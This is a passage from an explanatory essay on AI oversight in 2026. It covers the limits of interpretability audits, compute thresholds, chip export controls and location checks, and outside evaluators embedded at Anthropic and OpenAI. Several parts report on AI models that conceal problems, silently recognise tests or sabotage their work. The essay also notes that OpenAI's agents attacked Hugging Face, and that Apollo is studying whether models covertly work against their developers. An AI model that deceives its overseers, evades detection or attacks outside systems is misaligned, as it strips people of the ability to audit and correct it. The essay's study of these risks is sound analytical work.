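Another problem is telling whether a feature is real. Researchers often use automated scoring, in which one AI model describes what a feature responds to and a second task checks whether the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this scoring to networks whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, erasing anything the networks had learned. Features from the larger random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

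An autoencoder can find a "feature" that responds to a single word even in a random network, because the network preserves some of the structure of language. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score does not prove that a feature comes from something the model has learned. They do not claim that features from trained models are meaningless, because those features became less tied to particular words in later layers, while features in the random networks did not.

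Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on a trained language model, with parts of each autoencoder fixed at random values or allowed to move only slightly from random starting points. If the usual measures showed whether an autoencoder had found meaningful features, these versions should have scored much worse than fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
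| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

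That last finding is probably the most worrying for a safety auditor, because a concept that a model uses only when it detects a chance to deceive someone may be too rare to have a feature. Hendrycks and Hiscott predicted this kind of failure in their argument about unusual cases.

The Dallas experiment partly answers these studies. Its conclusion depends on what Haiku did when researchers changed its activations, not on how the feature labels scored, and no random network would have answered "Sacramento". But the partly random autoencoders also did well at making targeted changes. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction affects the model's behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction as one of its basic concepts.

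### Explaining everything and catching something

Critics have made a very good case that these methods cannot explain everything a model does, and Anthropic's researchers mostly agree. The methods can still help to detect a problem, just as an accountant can find a fraudulent payment without explaining every transaction in the books. The backwards calculation of the cosine, the suppressed reward-model features and the word "fictional" in the lens all revealed something the model had not stated in its output, even though most of the computation around them remained obscure.

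Finding no problem is much less informative than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their 2025 methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only a very modest reason to think it safe, because they could easily have missed a problem. Interpretability can therefore give a company good reason to delay a release but, on present evidence, little reason to go ahead. A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to use it to justify a release instead.

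The most relevant criticism of using interpretability for detection is that simpler methods often work better. If labelled examples are available, a developer should probably start with a probe. If varied prompting brings out a model's bad behaviour, the developer may not need to examine the model's internals. Interpretability is most useful when a model conceals something and behaves well throughout the test. So far, most successes in such cases have come from models in which researchers deliberately planted the problem.

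### The goal for 2027

Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also strongly expected interpretability to become an "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal was therefore presumably for something less complete.

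At the end of 2026, the published evidence falls well short of even the nearer goal. The Jacobian lens is progress, particularly for detecting when a model silently recognises a test. But "most" and "reliably" require a high success rate across many kinds of problem, and the published rates are low. Pooled agents solved the original auditing game 42% of the time, using training data and ordinary conversation as well as interpretability. Measuring reliability would also require testing harmless models to count false alarms. Anthropic included two harmless models among the five in a blind auditing exercise in 2026, but the three sabotaging models had not been trained to avoid detection.

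Amodei warned that interpretability might lose what he called a race with model intelligence. He thought export controls on advanced chips could help by giving democracies a lead of a year or two over China. He wanted democracies to use part of that lead to get interpretability ready before they built the most powerful systems.

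## Governing AI through computing power

Export controls on chips, which Amodei hopes will buy time for interpretability, are the best-known form of compute governance. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute governance appeals to governments because they can limit who has enough chips to build a powerful model without understanding what happens inside it.

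### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for this approach. The 19 authors include staff of OpenAI and GovAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio. They point out that developers need data, algorithms and compute, and that people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict an encryption algorithm called RSA, and failed. Chips are physical objects, and four of their properties help a regulator:

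- Detectable: a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- Excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Quantifiable: officials can count chips and measure how fast they are.
- Made by few suppliers: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and in 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

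These properties would let governments see who is developing advanced AI, direct compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. A government might keep a register of chips, for example, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

They also admit that detection has limits. Satellite images reveal most large data centres, but an owner could hide one underground or inside a factory, and finding the building does not show what its computers are doing. A finished model is much harder to control than a training run, because running a single copy takes relatively few chips. Compute governance therefore works best before a dangerous model exists, and can do little once somebody has stolen or published one.

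### From parameters to a legal threshold

Several laws use a training threshold, an amount of compute above which a developer has extra duties. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

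Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, training would take 20,000 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed.

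The result is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well under half the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models above its threshold to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

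The law also has to define which operations count towards the threshold. A recital in the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to its computation and other companies often do it later. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, fine-tuning added 14%. An increase of that size would make no difference to Llama, but it could push a model over the threshold if it was just below.

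### Does compute track risk?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that these thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She adds that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. She also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, thanks to better data and training methods.

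These examples have two weaknesses. BLOOM was about two years older, so the comparison shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that size makes no difference among models of the same age. Hooker also compares models by their number of parameters, while the laws count operations, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. She led the research lab at the AI company Cohere that made Aya, but this does not affect the comparison.

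Her point about what happens after the main training run has become stronger since 2024. A model can use more compute while answering, for instance by reasoning for longer, and this extra compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from such techniques and from refinements after initial training, although larger training runs still help. In AISI's hacking tests, newer models gained the most from a larger token allowance.

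Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after training can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A fivefold gain would make the Llama model perform like one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold, but would hardly change its official compute count.

Developers can also get under a threshold through distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one. The law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the smaller model could be nearly as capable and still use less than 10^25 FLOP. Fenwick adds that this might not work in Europe, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other evidence of what it can do.

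### The first-filter defence

Supporters reply that a threshold is only a first filter, used to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability evaluations then help to decide which safeguards those models need, much as they do under the companies' own frontier safety policies. Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about this role and describes the existing rules inaccurately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models for scrutiny.

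One big practical advantage of the filter is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to evaluate. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a closer review can clear them, but it does much less to answer the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because models below the threshold don't get that review. One limit that Sastry and colleagues list is that some narrow models can be dangerous despite using little compute. These could well include models trained directly on biological data, which worry some biologists more than chatbots do.

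A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In 2024 Hooker found that no model in use met the American threshold and that the European one would affect only a handful. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator with a small staff could not examine 165 models carefully.

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, combined with several other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures, but they think it is not obvious whether thresholds should rise or fall. As training becomes more efficient, less compute produces the same ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But smaller companies also begin to exceed it, which is a reason to raise it. The two sides disagree more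 about whether the present rules are worth having than about what a good rule would look like.

### Chips for sale and chips for rent

Export controls are the most developed and most actively enforced tool of compute governance. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The conditions included a 25% tariff, independent testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity American customers received.

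Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to late October 2026, then stopped the shipments in November without explaining why. China had also been holding them up because it wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The next generation, Blackwell, remains banned from sale to China.

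Chinese companies have been able to get round the ban by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

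The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit therefore allows 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a company would need about five months to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold and more than four years to reach 10^26, though it could still train many smaller models. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company couldn't avoid it by spreading one training run across several.

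Lawyers doubt that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the authority to restrict remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over such rentals. BIS now claims that the practice has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim as the discovery of an appliance that had been on the counter all along.

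Congress may settle the question. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. The Chip Security Act concerns smuggling. None had become law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

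### Finding a smuggled chip

Buyers can evade a ban on sales through smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a recent study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

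Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The response time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, since a busy network may have caused the delay.

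Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, though an industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States must install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, so that they can prove to BIS where their chips are.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, only a sixth of the number of H200s held in Hong Kong. Nvidia has not announced a deadline or penalties for refusing. The software will mostly track honest customers, while smugglers typically use shell companies that relabel the chips and disappear. It may still help indirectly, because a chip that stops reporting gives inspectors a reason to visit.

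The Chip Security Act would make this a legal duty. In March a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require tracking technology or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The version now attached to the defence act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

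### What cloud providers have to report

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Cloud providers are better placed to find out. Sastry and colleagues suggested that governments require providers and developers to report large training runs, which would give regulators months of warning before a powerful model is released.

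The narrower November rule requires data centres abroad to check who owns their customers. If they will not share the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia also plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

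The government learns much more from these checks about a customer's nationality than about what the customer is building. The rule applies to a Chinese company that rents 800 chips abroad but not to an American company that trains a far larger model. The checks could become the basis of a safety regime, since they require providers to collect information about large customers, but the legal requirements would have to change.

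### Checking an agreement to slow down

No international agreement to slow AI development exists, but people who want one often propose using compute to verify compliance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises earlier research suggesting that chip monitoring could verify a limit on large training runs, and that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or only running one. It is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, and good safety research can also make models more capable.

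Some current proposals would be hard to enforce if monitors could only count chips. The AI Futures Project wants companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to safety research that outsiders can see. Gan, an economist, models a company that at first gives 5% of its compute to safety, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. In his model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51%. These figures follow from his assumptions and do not estimate the real danger. But if the share given to safety matters that much, a company under pressure would have a strong reason to label its ordinary research as safety work, and counting chips would not reveal this.

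Some campaigners want to ban training above a much lower threshold, rather than just scrutinise it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asked developers to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Those who want a longer halt see little use in a threshold that lets a company proceed once it has filed its reports. Hooker's evidence on efficiency supports their case, because if each operation achieves more every year, a cap needs a wide margin to stay safe.

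But a lower cap is harder to enforce. A hundred A100s at full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have to look for fairly small groups of chips in universities and ordinary companies as well as in huge data centres. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone for privacy reasons. Supporters of a low cap have to accept either far more surveillance than a high cap would require or some cheating.

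### Backdoors and lost customers

One of chipmakers' two main objections to controls on their products is that a built-in way to track or disable a chip could also give access to hackers or a hostile government. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that Nvidia gave its software no power to switch chips off, partly to calm such fears, and let customers inspect the code. The objection is strong against remote off switches, which some supporters of compute governance have considered, but weak against location checks, which need only a signed reply from the chip.

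The second complaint is about lost business. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese rivals. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia's own finance chief said the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. Beijing was also blocking many of the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell. The short-term commercial cost therefore looks modest. Huang's longer-term point is harder to dismiss, because Chinese chipmakers gain customers whichever government keeps Nvidia out.

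Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect society to have time to adapt to AI, object more generally to restricting access. They argue that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave fewer people able to find flaws or build defences. They also think such limits are brittle, since the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues also worry about concentrated power and recommend reserving controls for risks that governments have to prevent in advance. That standard would justify restrictions on very large training runs more easily than a broad ban on sales to whole countries.

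### Safety or rivalry

Critics also say that export controls are more about competing with China than about safety. The controls' official purpose supports this, since BIS describes the rules of 2022 and 2023 as limiting China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recommended the Chip Security Act as a way to protect American leadership, industry and jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The controls also don't limit what American companies train at home, including OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

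Like Amodei, supporters answer that a lead over China would give democracies more time. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which is some evidence that the controls can create such a lead. However, a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to be careful. The export rules don't require that, and a company that is a year ahead may prefer to keep its lead.

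The controls could also make a later agreement harder to check. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures, and its government is steering companies towards Chinese chips. As those chips become more common, governments can learn and enforce less through TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. The concentration of suppliers was one of the four properties that made compute governance look feasible. Any treaty would then need China to open its own factories and data centres to inspection. However, treaty inspectors would also need location checks, customer checks and limits on rented compute, which the United States is now developing for a different purpose.

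## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Location checks can show where a company's chips are, but somebody has to look inside the company to learn what its models can do or how quickly they are improving. In the second half of 2026, outside evaluators began doing this for months at a time, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. They saw far more than earlier testers had, though the companies largely set the terms.

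### From a few days to several months

METR's earliest work with AI companies consisted of informal pilot evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude. It later asked people not to call these audits, because its aim was to develop evaluation methods and it did not claim to provide real oversight. In 2025 it began reviewing companies' own arguments about risk. When it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by AI models, its reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith. They thought the same methods would fail against a developer that tried to manipulate the review.

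METR then assessed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

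In his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed this kind of access for the whole industry. He urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*) and pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

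The usual comparison is with banking. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year, so they don't depend on occasional visits or on what a bank chooses to send. But bank examiners work for the state. A bank can't choose or refuse them, and the regulator can order changes. They keep most of their findings secret, but this matters less because the regulator can act on those findings. An evaluator embedded at an AI company has no such powers and can do little except publish, so limits on publication weaken it much more.

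Anthropic turned to METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture for outside evaluation. Accenture can spare people more easily than METR and SecureBio, which are small nonprofits, but its independence depends partly on what other business it does with Anthropic.

The most obvious benefit of embedding is that it gives evaluators more time. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of what an independent evaluation often needs under AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. An evaluator inside the company can start while a model is still in training and doesn't have to fit its work into the last week before a launch.

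### The conditions evaluators asked for

Six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced AI is, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League.

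The signatories want companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with each other or with company staff. They say an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. They also want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except where this would expose customers' data.

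The letter is most detailed on publication. Its signatories want evaluators to be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak to the company's board without a filter. A company could redact information only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering finding.

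Several signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they have an interest in companies taking on more evaluators and treating them well. The conditions are still reasonable, since a financial auditor would want most of them before signing a company's accounts. AI Evaluator Forum offers AEF-1 as one way to standardise such terms, and lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters. It also warns that embedded evaluation should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them.

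### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the fullest example so far of what deep access can produce. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the assessment began well before Amodei's pledge and is separate from the programme he announced. But McCandlish also says it illustrates why embedded evaluators are a good idea.

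METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down. Their effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

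The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, figures on compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

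Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met with METR often, collected and analysed data, and gave feedback. Outsiders could hardly have understood the data so quickly without them. Their help also means that METR relied on Anthropic employees for some of its evidence about Anthropic.

### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index had risen in two periods:

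acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before October 2025

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year at the new rate brings about as much progress on this index as two years at the old one.

Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including the internal models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone who had only the public models could argue this, as thezvi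 concedes.

The estimate also depends on whose models METR counts. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers, which is below the entire confidence interval for Anthropic alone. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low. For example, if the index now rises by 19 points a year, an earlier rate of 10 points a year gives an acceleration of 1.9, while an earlier rate of 13.6 gives 1.4. Another possible explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may be less reliable than Anthropic's.

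Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A confidence interval does not account for this variation because it reflects only the noise in the data under one method. METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty. METR puts the current pace at around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At 1.3, Anthropic would have gained about four extra months of progress in a year, and at 3, two extra years. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the central judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the project, so it was not unanimous.

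METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", because the index mostly covers work that is easy to check. In its time-horizon update two weeks later, METR found that models were still weak at tasks that require judgement. The doubling may therefore overstate how fast the models are improving at research as a whole, which also requires choosing good questions.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

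A company can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as buying more chips or hiring more people, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

If Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, AI would on this estimate account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. This calculation assumes that the effects of each cause can be added together. They may not be additive, since AI might help more in a company that has also hired more researchers. METR calls its estimate substantially uncertain, and it is much less certain than the 1.9 figure.

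Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one employee's productivity differs from a whole company's pace. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had also misjudged how AI affected their speed.

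Both figures could still be right. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time, a speedup of about 1.85 times. Waiting for experiments to finish could easily account for the unchanged half.

Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet do research by itself, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in this finding.

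Thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data is a poor basis for that prediction, particularly when the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A single doubling in speed also does not show that another will follow. Still, the result surprised Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

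### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and METR wrote at the top that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

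McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a good reason for some secrecy, because every competitor would like to know how Anthropic doubled its pace. But the same reason could be used to justify redacting almost anything interesting in the report, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction protected a research method or spared the company embarrassment.

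Anthropic's earlier disclosures make this harder to take on trust. As Brinsa recounts, the company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. Readers told only that the figure was below two might have imagined a much lower one, such as 1.2.

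METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL. Only someone who had read both versions could have made that comparison, so inside access can be useful even with heavy redaction.

The exact figure may also matter under Anthropic's own rules. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, the evidence that could settle the matter is probably in the material it removed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, which would let at least some outsiders read the full report.

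### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Each has its own assignment, as described by thezvi:

| Evaluator | First assignment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
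| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs with interpretability tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, will publish some lessons |

An evaluator can attempt much more with enough time. Apollo's assignment is to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not tried it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo could test only part of this in its three days with Astra. It now gets training data, intermediate versions of models and records of flagged behaviour.

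OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are better than METR's at Anthropic in one respect, because they rule out a bad reason for redaction, but no independent party determines what OpenAI's reason was.

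The evaluators still have much less access than an employee. According to thezvi, they cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment that would include internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further negotiation. Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow their six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access.

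OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House accord, and it plausibly does, but the pilot falls short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Nathan Calvin, who also criticises the narrow scope, thinks these collaborations are reasonable if they lead to better ones.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will help OpenAI's researchers improve their models and will report mainly to them. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny.

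None of these assignments repeats METR's Anthropic study by estimating how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. For that, outsiders have to use what OpenAI chooses to release. Later in November it published data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity on text the models were not trained on can reveal progress that benchmark scores miss. But it does not show whether people, chips or AI caused the improvement, so it can't be used to test METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic.

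Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal data with the forecasts suggests less dramatic change. The discrepancy may come from differences between the two companies or between the measures used. An evaluator with the same access to both companies could find out which.

### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety.

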